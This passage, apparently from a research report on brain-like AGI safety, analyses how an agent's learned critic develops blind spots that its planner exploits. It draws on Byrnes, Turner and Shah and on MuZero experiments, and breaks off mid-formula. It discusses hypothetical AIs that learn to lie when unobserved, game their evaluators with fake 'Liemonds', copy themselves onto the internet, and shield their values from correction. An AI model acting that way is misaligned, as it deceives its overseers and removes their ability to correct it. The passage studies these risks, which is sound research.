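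If every diamond in training was clear, the generator learns nothing about blue from the one-number rule, because colour never made two scores differ. It could still learn something from the slope rule, because the critic has some slope for blueness even at zero blueness. No reward has tested that slope, so it may be left over from the critic's random starting weights. Training would still adjust the generator to follow it, just as it would a slope learned from real diamonds.

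The agent also has to connect blueness with paint. A generator that had only learned to walk toward the blue stones in a display case would ignore the bucket of paint. A generator that had learned to plan around the concept "blue", and whose world-model covered paint, probably wouldn't ignore it.

### What counts as a visited state

The optimist's argument is sound for an agent that learns only from situations it has physically been in, but a brain-like agent also learns from situations it has imagined. In Byrnes's design the critic scores thoughts, so an agent can learn from merely considering counterfeiting. If the critic's score is high, the thought is first reinforced before the agent has acted on it. The protection is therefore much narrower, covering only thoughts the generator has never had and thoughts similar enough to be reinforced along with the ones it has had.

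The pessimist said the generator would think of counterfeiting, because an agent that can plan to open a print shop already has most of what it needs to plan that too. The optimist agreed that a capable agent could come up with the plan, but argued that it wouldn't especially want to, because training had shaped it to produce plans that earn real money, and those involve different steps. The optimist also found it odd that a world-model would understand counterfeiting while the critic couldn't recognize it, since both work from the same features.

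That last point has some force in Byrnes's design, where the critic takes its input from activity inside the generator. Once the agent has a concept of counterfeit money, the critic can respond to it. But the critic hasn't been trained on the results of using counterfeit money, so at first its score has to come from related concepts, such as "money" and "printing", that led to good results in training. It will probably score forged notes about as highly as real ones. The forgery plan then needs only a small advantage, such as being quicker, for the agent to choose it.

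The blue-paint argument covers blind spots built on a feature that varied among the agent's thoughts in training and that the critic overrated. The unvisited-states argument covers isolated blind spots that share no rewarded feature with anything the agent has thought about, such as a string of nonsense that gets an enormous score. Training doesn't push the generator toward these, and only a very wide search or one that follows the slope of the critic's score is likely to reach them. Counterfeiting falls between the two because it is a new means to a familiar end, and neither argument settles that case. The outcome depends on whether the generator extends its habits to new means faster than the critic learns the value of those means.

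The pessimist also argued that in such cases the actor will sometimes propose a harmful plan, because it imperfectly copies a critic that imperfectly copies what people want, and the two sets of errors are very unlikely to cancel completely. That is true, but a small search doesn't need p to be zero. In the earlier table, an agent comparing 100 plans ran a risk of only 1 per cent. For an agent comparing a million plans to run the same risk, p would have to be about 1 in 100 million, and it is hard to see what in its training would keep p that low.

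## When hard-coded reward corrects the critic, and when it does not

The estimates of how fast the proposal rate p could climb assumed that nothing corrects the critic. In a brain-like agent, the steering subsystem often corrects it by reacting to what happens when the agent acts on its plans.

### Two bad dinners

The woman's critic gave the noodle shop credit for a chance meeting with a friend, so it scores the shop at 9, but a meal there brings a reward of only 3. Leftovers have a score of 5 and bring a reward of 5. She goes to the shop, and the error is 3 − 9 = −6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the shop's score falls to 6. That still beats leftovers, so she goes again, and the score falls to 4.5. Leftovers now score higher, so she stays in on the third evening. The mistake led her to eat two dinners that each brought 2 less reward than leftovers would have.

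The shop's score is still 1.5 too high, but this no longer affects her choice. The correction also lowers the scores of thoughts that share concepts with this one, such as eating at the noodle shop across the road. That helps if her critic overrates both shops for the same reason. Scores that are too low last longer. If the critic scores an excellent restaurant at 4, she never goes there, so she never gets the reward that would correct the score.

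An agent that acts on its own scores gathers evidence about the options it overrates. In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this process corrective feedback. They tested it with a small neural network on a problem where each choice brings its reward immediately. The network's errors tended to shrink in the situations that the agent's choices favoured, until learning levelled off after about 25 rounds.

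This is a good reason to doubt that a generator could keep exploiting the same error forever. But the agent has to act on an exploit to correct it. Take the earlier case of 1,000 unrelated exploits, each of which comes up once in 10 million thoughts. Suppose the agent acts on every exploit it thinks of, and one disappointment is enough to fix the score. At three thoughts a second, the agent carries out 900 bad plans and fixes their scores in about three months of continuous thinking. Fixing all 1,000 takes more than nine months.

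### Harm that comes too early or too late

Two poor dinners do little harm, and they make the critic's score accurate. But if an agent overrates a plan that involves deleting a company's only backups, the negative error makes a second deletion less likely but doesn't restore the lost data, however fast the critic learns.

Delayed harm causes a different problem, because on Byrnes's account the critic mostly predicts the steering subsystem's next independent signal. He imagines a jelly bean that tastes good now but will make the eater lose an arm tomorrow. He says a person would refuse it because she would think about tomorrow, and the critic would score that thought badly.

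This works if she sees the harm coming. If she doesn't, the first signal after she eats the jelly bean is pleasant, and the jelly bean's score goes up. When the injury comes, she is thinking about something else, and the crude rule for assigning credit lowers the score of whatever thought is active. The jelly bean's score falls only if she works out the connection and thinks about the jelly bean while she feels bad about her arm.

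### Targets that are themselves estimates

The critic often learns from its own later scores, so one wrong score can serve as the target for another. Kumar, Gupta and Levine illustrate this with a small branching problem. The agent starts at the top and turns left or right twice, ending in one of four places, where it receives a reward. It passes through the top on every attempt but reaches each end less often. So training keeps moving the score at the top toward the scores at the ends, which are wrong and seldom get corrected. The network also treats some places as similar, so a bad update at one can spoil a correct score at another.

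Kumar and colleagues gave a learner every possible step in a simulated task of this general type, so it didn't lack experience, but errors still grew during long stretches of training in the situations it visited most. They also proved that for some problems with 2^H situations, Q-learning needs at least on the order of γ^(−H) rounds of training, even if the network could represent the right scores almost perfectly. With γ at 0.9, that figure is about 190 for H = 50 and about 38,000 for H = 100. Training on the final situations first and working backward is far faster, and their method approximates that order by giving less weight to updates whose targets are probably wrong.

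Byrnes's answer to slow learning was that concepts such as "getting noodles" stay active from the first thought to the meal, so one correction reaches every step. That answer also applies here, but the shared features in the branching problem spread errors as well as corrections. A concept that stays active will help if the plans containing it deserve similar scores, but if a sound plan and a bad one share it, each will pull the other's score the wrong way.

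### When the steering subsystem defers

While the woman is walking to the shop, her brainstem has no evidence about noodles. Byrnes proposes that each thought assessor has at its core a predictor, which learns to output now what its training signal will be a fraction of a second later, say 0.3 seconds. When the steering subsystem has evidence of its own, it sends a training signal based on that evidence ("override mode"). Otherwise, as on the walk to the shop, it sends the predictor's own output back as the training signal ("defer-to-predictor mode").

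He adds that a real brain probably mixes the two. Write w for the weight on independent evidence, and R for the value that this evidence supports. The target is then wR + (1 − w)V, so the error is

w(R − V)

If a thought scores 9 but should score 3, the error is −6 when w is 1 and −0.6 when w is 0.1. When w is 0, any steady score matches its own target, whether it is 3, 9 or 90, so there is no error however long the thought lasts.

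If a person's thoughts change while the steering subsystem is deferring to the critic, the critic's score for each new thought becomes the target for its score for the previous one. These updates don't check the scores against anything outside the critic. The scores become accurate only because an override eventually comes, and the critic does best over time by predicting that override as early as it can. Dinner brings an override within the hour, but a plan to retire to the coast may not bring one for thirty years. An idle fantasy may never bring one, which could be part of the reason for wishful thinking.

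The brain also skips some updates, which adds to this. Byrnes thinks people need to skip them in order to put a plan aside for the afternoon and come back to it without lowering its value. But a plan that someone keeps putting aside can stay overrated indefinitely.

Agents that learn from a fixed record of past experience, without acting, have a similar problem, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) studied in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. Such an agent's training targets include its own scores for actions that the record doesn't cover. Errors in those scores build up from one update to the next, and the agent can't discover them because it never tries the actions. Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by restricting which actions could enter the targets. A brain-like agent that spent most of its time planning would be in much the same position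 between actions.

Sometimes hard-coded circuitry overrides a learned prediction because nothing is happening. Byrnes cites a story by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear vanished for good. On Byrnes's reading, the brainstem stopped deferring to the prediction of danger and forced the body to calm down, and the resulting error retrained the predictor. Designers could give an AGI a similar time limit on high scores, so that a thought would lose value if it stayed attractive for long without bringing any reward. The limit would also penalise sound plans that take a long time to bring reward.

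Even repeated experience may not bring an override. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, gives the example of someone whose heart races at the thought of a spider. The predictor that forecasts this reaction also triggers it, so the forecast comes true. Nothing in the brain signals that a garden spider doesn't merit the reaction. The person may therefore see thousands of harmless spiders and still react the same way, and may need carefully planned exposure therapy.

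### Whether the habit of trying odd plans survives

The pessimist in the LessWrong exchange about ActorCriticBot argued that even if corrections arrived soon enough, they would fix the critic but leave the generator's habits intact. In the pessimist's rough example, the generator finds a new exploit about every 100 training steps. The critic scores it very highly, which reinforces whatever led the generator to try something odd. People label the outcome as bad, and the critic's score comes down over about 50 steps. The habit of trying odd plans then stops getting stronger, but it doesn't weaken, because the labels train only the critic. About 50 steps later, the generator finds another exploit.

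On these figures, the agent spends half its time exploiting one error or another. The pessimist thought this occasional reinforcement might be enough for the habit to survive weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking a network's connection strengths.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) distinguishes idiosyncratic hacks, such as the odd sequences of moves that early game-playing agents used to get high scores on Atari games, from a general tendency toward hacky behaviour that carries over to new tasks. The essay is about errors in the reward, but the distinction also applies to errors in a critic. Lowering the critic's score for one plan gets rid of an idiosyncratic exploit, but does much less against a general tendency, because the next odd plan will also start with a high score.

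The optimist replied that trying weird hacks would yield roughly zero net reinforcement, while ordinary ways of getting diamonds would keep being reinforced. The ordinary habits would gradually take over and fill more of the agent's experience, which would make the agent even better at getting real diamonds.

The outcome depends on which habit grows faster. Suppose 1 plan in 100 is odd at the start. If each cycle makes the odd-plan habit 1.5 times as strong and the ordinary habits twice as strong, only about 1 plan in 1,760 is odd after ten cycles. If the two growth rates are swapped, about 15 per cent of plans are odd after ten cycles.

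The optimist's reply has a weak point in actor-critic training, where reinforcement depends on prediction error. Once the critic predicts ordinary successes accurately, they produce almost no error and stop strengthening the habits behind them. A new exploit still produces a positive error. Suppose the critic values the agent's usual plan at 5 and the plan earns a reward of 5, while it values the exploit at 10 and the exploit earns nothing. With γ at 1, the error is +5 when the agent thinks of the exploit and −10 when the exploit fails. If both errors reach the habit of thinking up odd plans, the total is −5 and the habit weakens. If only the first error reaches it, the habit strengthens.

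The pessimist's agent is built so that only the first one does. Byrnes's design is harder to judge, because the failure may come hours after the impulse to try something odd. Much of the −10 could then fall on thoughts about carrying out that particular plan, leaving the impulse mostly unpunished. The optimist's estimate of zero net reinforcement therefore assumes that enough of the penalty reaches the impulse. Designers might arrange this by sending the correction to the generator as well.

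### When the reward pays for the fault

The steering subsystem can correct only what it can detect. Imagine an agent whose reward depends on how people react to its answers. An honest answer brings 2, a lie that people believe brings 5, and a lie that they catch brings −10. If they catch a fraction q of its lies, a lie brings on average

5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q

This is better than honesty whenever people catch fewer than one lie in five.

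Suppose the critic starts out scoring all lies at −5. That is much too low as a prediction of reward for a lie nobody will check, though it may be about right by the designers' standard. If the agent ever tells such a lie, perhaps by accident, the reward of 5 is higher than the critic predicted, so the critic raises its score for that kind of lie. With more experience, it learns to give high scores to lies that nobody will check and low scores to the rest. Every update makes the critic's predictions more accurate, and together the updates make the agent better at lying.

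Byrnes expects something similar on a larger scale. He describes a laboratory AGI whose reward depends only on its visible behaviour and the state of the world. At first it breaks rules in small ways that it could explain away. Nobody catches it, it gets the reward, and its desires shift toward breaking rules when unobserved. Eventually it might copy itself onto the internet and start gathering resources.

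Correction shrinks the critic's error, V − R, in situations the agent encounters, but does not change the designers' error, R − U. Byrnes calls the extreme result over-sculpting, because training has fit the agent's desires too closely to the reward function. Such an agent has few of the blind spots this report is about, but it might threaten people's families to get good feedback from them.

### Freezing the critic

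The obvious response is to stop training the critic at some point, such as when the agent leaves the laboratory. Byrnes says an AGI must keep learning about the world to get anything important done, but stopping the updates to its desires seems less crazy to him. He expects this to reduce its abilities only a little, because an agent can do a lot through foresight without acquiring new desires. The optimist on LessWrong doubted that an AGI with a frozen value function could compete.

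A frozen critic becomes outdated because the generator's concepts, which it scores, keep developing. Suppose the agent had a single concept for banknotes during training, and the critic scored it at 8. Later, the agent's world-model learns to tell real notes from forged ones. The frozen critic can't learn a separate score for each. If both new concepts resemble the old one, both score about 8, and forging money looks as good as earning it. If the new concepts are unlike any the critic was trained on, even real money may score close to zero.

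Byrnes calls this concept extrapolation, and he considers it the main danger of under-sculpting, or updating desires too little. He applies it to his own 2023 plan, in which engineers would find the concept "human flourishing" inside an AGI and set its score very high. As the AGI learned more, it might replace that concept with better ones whose scores started at neutral, and end up caring about none of them. He thinks people underestimate this risk because of a kind of illusion. A person can judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing by consulting her own reactions to it, which still work, but the AGI would have no such reactions to consult.

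He considers a second problem with under-sculpting less serious. The desires an agent ends up with would depend on when training stopped and the order of its experiences, so they would be harder to predict than those of an agent that simply pursued reward.

The riskiest arrangement is probably to freeze the critic while the generator still learns from its scores. Nothing would then lower a mistakenly high score, and p could climb as quickly as it did in the earlier calculations. Both commenters on LessWrong accepted that the value function should keep learning if the rest of the agent does. The pessimist added that designers should freeze all of the agent's networks when people can't label the results of a task. Applied strictly, that rule would also stop the world-model from learning, and Byrnes thinks an AGI has to keep updating its world-model. Designers could compromise by letting the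 world-model learn while pausing the reinforcement of plans.

Byrnes doubts that designers could instead stop training at a point where the critic has learned what they meant but has not yet learned the loopholes. "Don't be misleading" doesn't seem to him any simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", and the agent would probably learn the second one first, because people get visibly annoyed when they catch it misleading them.

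He has more hope for pausing only certain updates, and he thinks human compassion works this way. On his hypothesis, one of the brain's predictors learns to detect other people, but its learning rate is zero unless someone is physically present. It still responds to thoughts about people who are elsewhere. This would explain why most of us don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even though we could often get away with it. A commenter on the post objected that for most of history people lived alongside slaves, saw their suffering every day, and had no moral objection. Having people present during learning evidently doesn't guarantee that the predictor learns something good. A pause also preserves whatever the critic has already learned, including its blind spots.

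Regular inspection might catch some of the errors that a pause preserves. But Byrnes points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that a brain-like AGI would keep changing as it ran, so its developers would have to keep stopping it to inspect it again. A less careful company could let its own system run at full speed and pull ahead.

The agent might also decide to stop the updates. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. Someone leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would turn down a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. Similarly, a capable AGI could avoid experiences that would change its desires, or edit its own learning rates. If its main aim came from a blind spot, it could protect that aim from the disappointment that would correct it. Byrnes calls protecting current desires a very strong default but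 not a certainty, because people often welcome the ways their desires change as they get older.

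## Whether an agent would look for errors in its own values

An agent that can protect its aims from retraining might also protect itself from its own critic. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a series of essays in 2022 that capable agents would tend to do this. In his view, an agent looks for errors in an evaluator only if it wants high evaluations, and designers don't need to build an agent that wants them.

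### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She can choose whether he becomes a "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well, or an "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well.

Evaluation-child chooses plans by how highly his mental model of his mother rates them. At first he studies, because studying rates well. Then he gets better at modelling her. Because she has a crush on his gym teacher, plans that keep him near the teacher rate slightly higher than they should, so he studies a bit less and spends a bit more time at the gym. Once he is much cleverer, he works out how the model produces its ratings and discovers that writing a certain string of symbols on a blackboard while tilting his head 63 degrees to the left would get a rating of ten million instead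 of the usual eight or nine. He has every reason to do it, since he cares only about the rating.

Turner describes a morning when value-child's friends are talking about the video game Fortnite before class. Value-child predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game during maths and learn less, so he finds an excuse to walk off. His prediction about how much he would learn changes what he does, but he never looks for a plan that he would rate highly.

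Turner calls evaluation-child's kind of motivation grader optimization. A grader optimizer mainly or only aims for a high output from some evaluator. It doesn't have to tamper with anything, since even if the mother were dead, her son could still search for plans that she would have rated highly. The term describes a trained agent's aim, not how people trained it, and a teacher who hands out grades might well produce a value-child.

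Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that holds up against an agent of the same intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He also expects a superintelligent agent to fool its rater whether it wants a high rating for serving human values or for something as simple as planting flowers. This suggests to him that the problem comes from aiming at ratings and has little to do with the complexity of human values.

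### What counts as the agent's aim

A brain-like agent keeps the thoughts that its critic scores highly, so it sounds like evaluation-child. But Byrnes thought Turner's objection applied only to evaluators that are simple, never updated, and used to judge an enormous range of plans. After the two talked, Turner added a clarification in December 2022 that using an evaluator doesn't make an agent a grader optimizer. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he has used an evaluator. He would be a grader optimizer only if his sole goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

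He illustrates this with two stories about Bill. In one, Bill finds his workshop windows broken and his diamonds gone. He thinks of calling the police, considers whether to spend a few more seconds on other ideas, and sticks to thoughts that he expects to help get the diamonds back. In the other, Bill lies on his bed wanting only to believe that he has diamonds, and he has studied neuroscience to get better at deluding himself. Bill's brain scores his plans in both stories, but he is a grader optimizer only in the second.

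Byrnes later put the distinction in terms of the world-model. In people, he says, the evaluator is roughly valence, and it is nearly a tautology that people do what they feel motivated to do. A hedonist, more specifically, thinks about how to get good feelings and does whatever will bring them. An agent's goal is always some part of its world-model, such as the part that represents diamonds or the part that represents its own critic giving a high score. Byrnes sees obvious reasons why powerful model-based reinforcement learning might produce a hedonist, but he doesn't think it has to.

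The crude rule for assigning credit could be one such reason. The hungry woman's world-model includes herself, so she can have the thought "I'd feel great about this". If that thought is often active when reward arrives, it gets credit, and her critic may learn to score it highly no matter what "this" refers to. So training might turn a brain-like agent into a grader optimizer, even though having a critic doesn't by itself make it one.

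### Choosing what to think about

The rest of Turner's argument concerns agents that can think about their own thinking. Suppose an agent picks its plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce. Deciding what to think about next is also a kind of plan, so the agent makes that decision the same way. It also knows enough about its own mind to predict that certain lines of thought would fool it, such as imagining in detail a superintelligence that wants to win it over. It expects to make fewer diamonds if it is fooled, so it thinks about better ways to synthesise them instead.

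Turner's distinction has practical consequences, as the earlier table of search sizes illustrates. An agent that knew those figures and cared about true worth would stop at 100 plans, before the harm from exploits began to outweigh the gains from searching. An agent that cared about the score would keep searching, even with the same generator and critic, because the winner's score only rises as the search grows.

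But the agent can avoid the exploits only if it knows about them. If it believed that its critic made only ordinary errors, it would choose the widest search even if it meant well. Its blind spots tend to be in areas where it has little experience, so it may not know about them. It might still know that some planning methods are risky in general. The optimist in *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* points out that people don't pay someone to devise the most convincing-looking plan possible and then follow it.

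Turner has written preliminary code for a diamond-seeking planner, which he says leaves a lot out. The planner starts with an empty plan, draws five possible changes from the generator, and adopts a change if it raises the critic's score. It repeats this until the generator can't find an improvement, then acts. Nothing in the loop checks whether a higher score means more diamonds. In 200 rounds, the planner could consider 1,000 changes and keep any that the critic overrated enough to raise the plan's score. The agent is safe only if its generator rarely proposes changes that the critic overrates in this way.

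Turner accepts that value-child will sometimes get fooled. A commenter suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him work harder, ask a friend to operate, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said that value-child wasn't looking for a plan he would overrate. Turner thinks that mistakes of this kind are usually small. For example, he might wrongly pass over a research project because he was grumpy when he considered it, but he doesn't expect such a mistake to kill him. The surgery example fits badly with this, because value-child's mistake was fatal even though he wasn't looking for it.

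Turner also allows that one part of an agent might exploit another. According to his "shard theory", an agent's values are many learned influences on its decisions, each active in certain situations. A person's desire for luxuries might lead them to consider buying a golden laptop and to dwell on how the purchase will stimulate the economy, because this appeals to their desire to help people. Turner thinks this is what people usually call motivated reasoning. He expects it to disappear once an agent is clever enough to find a compromise among its values.

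It is hard to say what that deal would contain. *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, an essay that criticises Turner's proposal for training a diamond-seeking AI, points out that the strongest desire doesn't always survive reflection. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faintly uneasy about it, but after thinking it over, only the unease may remain. Turner replied that an agent whose decisions depend mainly on diamonds would reject any deal that it expected to produce fewer of them, provided its desire for diamonds is strong when it negotiates. The agent also has to foresee where the deal will lead, which is hard if it is about to become much cleverer.

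### Diamonds and Liemonds

The pessimist in the LessWrong exchange answered Turner with a thought experiment about Liemonds, fakes that an agent's value function counts as diamonds and that are much easier to make. When deciding what to think about next, the agent could simulate other superintelligences, research diamonds, or research Liemonds. It rules out the simulation because a simulated superintelligence might hack it. Then it notices that it can make far more Liemonds than diamonds, so it starts working on Liemonds.

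An agent that exploits an error in its value function isn't deceiving itself. The pessimist compares two ways an agent could get a fake million dollars. It could alter its own mind so that it believed it had the money, but its current value function would give this plan a low score because the predicted future contains no money. Or it could print forged notes that its value function rates as highly as real ones. This plan would score well, and only the people who trained the agent would object to it.

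Suppose a diamond costs 100 to make, a Liemond costs 1, and the agent has 10,000 to spend. It can make 100 diamonds or 10,000 Liemonds. A critic that values a Liemond as much as a diamond scores the two plans at 100 and 10,000, but the designers would score them at 100 and 0.

The optimist replied, as with counterfeiting, that the agent has no reason to seek Liemonds in particular. When it wants more diamonds, it will look up how people make them or go to a jeweller, and what it learns will be about diamonds. It has a general-purpose planner, but it uses the planner for tasks such as finding a route or getting a promotion, and never has a reason to ask it for the highest score its value function can give.

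The pessimist thought this described a fairly unintelligent agent. A clever agent would compare several plans and notice one that scored a hundred times higher than the rest. It could also come up with the idea of a Liemond without ever having seen one. Nikola Tesla had no concept of a three-phase motor until he worked one out from what he knew about electricity and magnetism.

The pessimist also gave the example of a person who cares about saving lives. This person might decide that people uploaded into a pleasant computer simulation would still be alive, and so start helping people freeze their heads for later uploading, even though all of the person's experience of saving lives involved people with bodies and genes. Judged by what evolution selected for, the plan is a weird hack, but a person could reach it just by thinking hard about how to save lives.

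This example seriously weakens the optimist's reply, because the person never set out to get a high score. They were looking for ways to save lives, and they came up with uploading because their concept of a life was broad enough to include it. In the same way, an agent looking for ways to get diamonds will come up with Liemonds if its concept of a diamond is broad enough. If 1 in 500 of its ideas for getting diamonds leads to Liemonds, the agent is more likely than not to have thought of them after 350 ideas. The optimist could say that the true rate is far lower and falls with experience, which might be so for an agent that buys its diamonds. But an agent that spends years looking for cheaper ways to make diamonds is considering just the kind of ideas that lead to Liemonds.

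Another commenter on Turner's essays distinguished between two kinds of input. Some would come up only through random sampling or a deliberate attack, such as a sequence of flashing lights that makes a person like kicking puppies. Others, such as a series of videos that teaches knitting, are missing from the training data, but the data strongly imply that they could exist. Turner's argument is most convincing for inputs like the flashing lights. Liemonds are closer to the knitting videos, because an agent that knows a lot about diamonds and manufacturing has most of what it needs to think of them.

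Getting more stones from the same resources matters much less if the critic doesn't keep rewarding quantity. If its score levelled off at 100 stones, the two plans in the example would score the same, and the agent might well carry out whichever it thought of first.

The agent might also correct its concept before it acts. The optimist expects it to treat "diamond" as referring to something in the world that it may have slightly misunderstood, and to find out what diamonds really are. In Byrnes's design, learning that Liemonds aren't diamonds would update the world-model, but it might not lower the critic's score for them if the critic had learned to score anything hard and sparkling highly. People also differ in whether they still enjoy a ring after learning that it's fake.

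Later reward may correct the critic's score for Liemonds or reinforce it. The pessimist assumed that the trainers gave reward only for real diamonds, so training never tested that score. If the steering subsystem can tell Liemonds from real diamonds, the first batch will bring less reward than the critic predicted, and the score will fall. If it can't, further training will make the agent want Liemonds more.

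### The programmer's point of view

Byrnes made a related objection to Turner's essays. Suppose a programmer wants an AGI to want diamonds, as the programmer understands the word. A grader optimizer pursues diamonds as the evaluator understands them, and it will find cases where the evaluator and the programmer disagree. Turner's preferred AGI instead uses its own understanding of diamonds, and will find cases where that differs from the programmer's. It will see these as excellent ways to make lots of diamonds, not as exploits. Byrnes says this AGI seems free of internal conflict only because the programmer is no longer being considered, and the conflict is now between the programmer and the agent.

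In the revised version of his series, Byrnes claims that a clever solution and a loophole do not differ in principle. Suppose a designer asks two agents for cheaper diamonds. One finds a new way to grow them in a laboratory, and the other invents Liemonds. Both have found a cheap, unfamiliar process that their critics score highly. The designer calls one a breakthrough and the other a cheat because of what the designer had in mind. An agent whose critic hasn't learned the designer's intent can't use that intent to sort its own ideas. It could avoid all unfamiliar processes, but then it would never find the breakthrough.

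Turner replies that an agent can have different values from someone without searching for the differences. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't looking for drinks that the child would rate highly and he would rate poorly. If one fanatic prefers pink diamonds and another prefers white ones, he expects both to end up making diamonds, however intelligent they become. He accepts that an AI that valued paperclips would be a disaster for people, but he doesn't attribute this to the optimizer's curse.

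He is right about the child's motives. But to predict what an agent will do, a designer needs to know how far its concept departs from the intended one and how hard the agent will pursue the difference. An agent that prefers pink diamonds to white ones still leaves the designer with diamonds, but one that counts Liemonds as diamonds may leave the designer with none.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made a broader version of this argument in the comments on one of Turner's essays. In his view, any AI that does useful work will select its plans very strongly for something, so its developers need a reason to expect that it will select for good outcomes. Evaluation-child might trick the evaluator, but value-child's mother might also instil a slightly different value from the one she intended. She might get "almost-value-child", who values difficult challenges,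 enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Shah objects that Turner counts the risk of a bad evaluator against evaluation-child but doesn't count the risk of a bad value against value-child.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. A liking for candy might consist of thousands of small influences on a person's decisions, and someone who lost a few of them would still like candy. Shah agreed but worried about influences that point at the wrong thing. People might reward an agent for producing pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds. Or they might reward it for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" when the rocks happened to be diamonds, and the agent might later fill the universe with quartz.

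Shah also doubts that an agent is safe just because it considers only two or three plans at a time. A capable agent's plans won't be random, so its safety depends on the process that produced them. In the terms used earlier, a small search helps only if the proposal rate p is also low.

A commenter on Turner's side argued that grader optimization requires more to go right than the alternative. It needs both an evaluator that the agent can't exploit and an agent that really aims at that evaluator's ratings, while the alternative needs only an agent that really aims at diamonds. Shah replied that these requirements overlap, because people trying to instil a desire for diamonds have to judge the agent's plans accurately during training, or they will reinforce the wrong desires. If they can judge plans that well, they already have a robust evaluator.

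He admitted that this argument is loose. An 80 per cent solution to the problem of evaluating plans might be good enough for instilling values, while an evaluator that has to withstand a grader optimizer might need to be better than 99 per cent. This large concession favours Turner, because an evaluator used only in training doesn't face an agent trying to fool it. But it helps a brain-like agent less than it might seem to, because the critic in Byrnes's design keeps selecting thoughts for as long as the agent runs, and the generator keeps learning from its scores. Even if the agent never tries to fool its critic, the critic has to score far more thoughts than an evaluator used only in training.

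The two ended up with fairly similar views. The commenter still found direct desires more promising on balance but agreed that this wasn't obvious. Shah said that, if forced to choose, he would pick grader optimizers, because people don't know exactly what they want an AI to want. They might prefer it to follow some process, such as doing scientific research and nothing else, and he thinks an agent with fixed values of its own is poorly suited to that.

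Shah also questioned whether reflection gives value-child any special advantage. He imagines a diamond-making AI that discovers a way to use slightly less energy but leaves some impurities. With fleets of factories, even a saving of 0.001 per cent matters, so the AI has to think hard about how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency keeps producing borderline cases, and it has to keep its own ideas from distorting its concept of a diamond. Shah thinks it makes no sense to talk about errors in an agent's values if the agent can't reflect on them at all, because it has nothing to compare them with.

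Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, suggested that the agent could compare its values with an ideal standard. Suppose the agent is loyal to that standard and regards its critic as a rough estimate of it. The agent could then work out that a very wide search for the plan its critic rates highest would probably go badly by the ideal standard, and decide against the search. It could also agree to replace its critic with a better one.

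Turner instead thinks that a person has only the learned influences, with no further standard for judging them. That makes his theory simpler, but it limits what his reflective agent can notice. The agent can predict that a trick would leave it with fewer of the things it now counts as diamonds, but it can't notice that it is counting the wrong things unless doing so conflicts with another of its values.

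### Three failures that people describe in the same words

People in this debate use phrases such as "exploiting the value function" for at least three kinds of failure. One way to tell them apart is to imagine someone explaining all the facts to the agent just before it acts.

Evaluation-child would carry on at the blackboard even though he already knows that the symbols have nothing to do with schoolwork. This is deliberate self-deception, or close to it. Turner's argument against it holds up well, because an agent that aims at things in the world has no motive to deceive itself, and having a critic doesn't give it one. It is still uncertain whether training will produce such an agent or a hedonist.

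Suppose a boy wants to work harder and is about to let his friend operate on his brain. He would call off the operation if he realized it would kill him, so his error is accidental. Reflection helps an agent avoid such errors to the extent that it knows its weak points and has time to consider them. But an agent can still choose a plan because of an accidental error, and the more plans it compares, the more of these errors it will encounter, whatever its motives.

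If the Liemond-maker were told that its designers meant only real diamonds, it would keep making Liemonds unless it also cared about what they meant. It is faithfully pursuing the wrong concept, and Byrnes and Shah are right that Turner's argument offers no protection in this case. Reflection could even make things worse, because an agent that counts Liemonds as diamonds can foresee that a corrected critic would lead it to make far fewer of them. It therefore has the same reason to avoid that correction as value-child has to avoid becoming lazy.

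## Experiments on agents that plan with a learned value function

The agents in that debate are hypothetical, but some existing programs also choose actions by searching for plans that learned networks score highly. These programs play games or control simulated robots, so researchers can carry out a plan and compare its score with the result. They can also vary how much the agent searches and see whether it does better or worse.

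### Searching beyond the generator's habits

DeepMind's MuZero plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. It learns a world-model, a value network that scores situations, and a policy network (the policy prior) that suggests moves. Before each move, it runs a tree search. It simulates a sequence of moves with the world-model, scores the resulting situation, and repeats this many times, focusing on moves that have done well so far. The policy prior is then trained to copy the search's choices. In the earlier calculation, this kind of copying raised the proposal rate p from 1 in 10,000 to 63 per cent in two rounds.

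In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They took situations that the agents reached in play and listed every possible sequence of the next few moves, 256 sequences in each game. For each sequence, they compared the world-model's predicted reward with the reward the game would give. In all three games, the less likely an agent was to play a sequence, the less accurate the prediction tended to be, and this pattern seemed to become stronger with training. Early world-models were also bad at evaluating what the same agent would do later in training, when it played better. So an agent could not have found its later, better play only by searching harder with its early model.

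He and colleagues then replaced the policy prior with one that treated all moves as equally likely. In Cart Pole, the search still worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search using the game's true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. When they restored the original prior, the search improved only slightly on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and not at all in Breakout. They also found that, in Cart Pole, the world-model's errors were smaller on the lines of play that the search followed when the prior guided it.

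The rule that MuZero uses to pick the next move to examine explains why the prior has so much influence. The search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + cπ√N / (1 + m)

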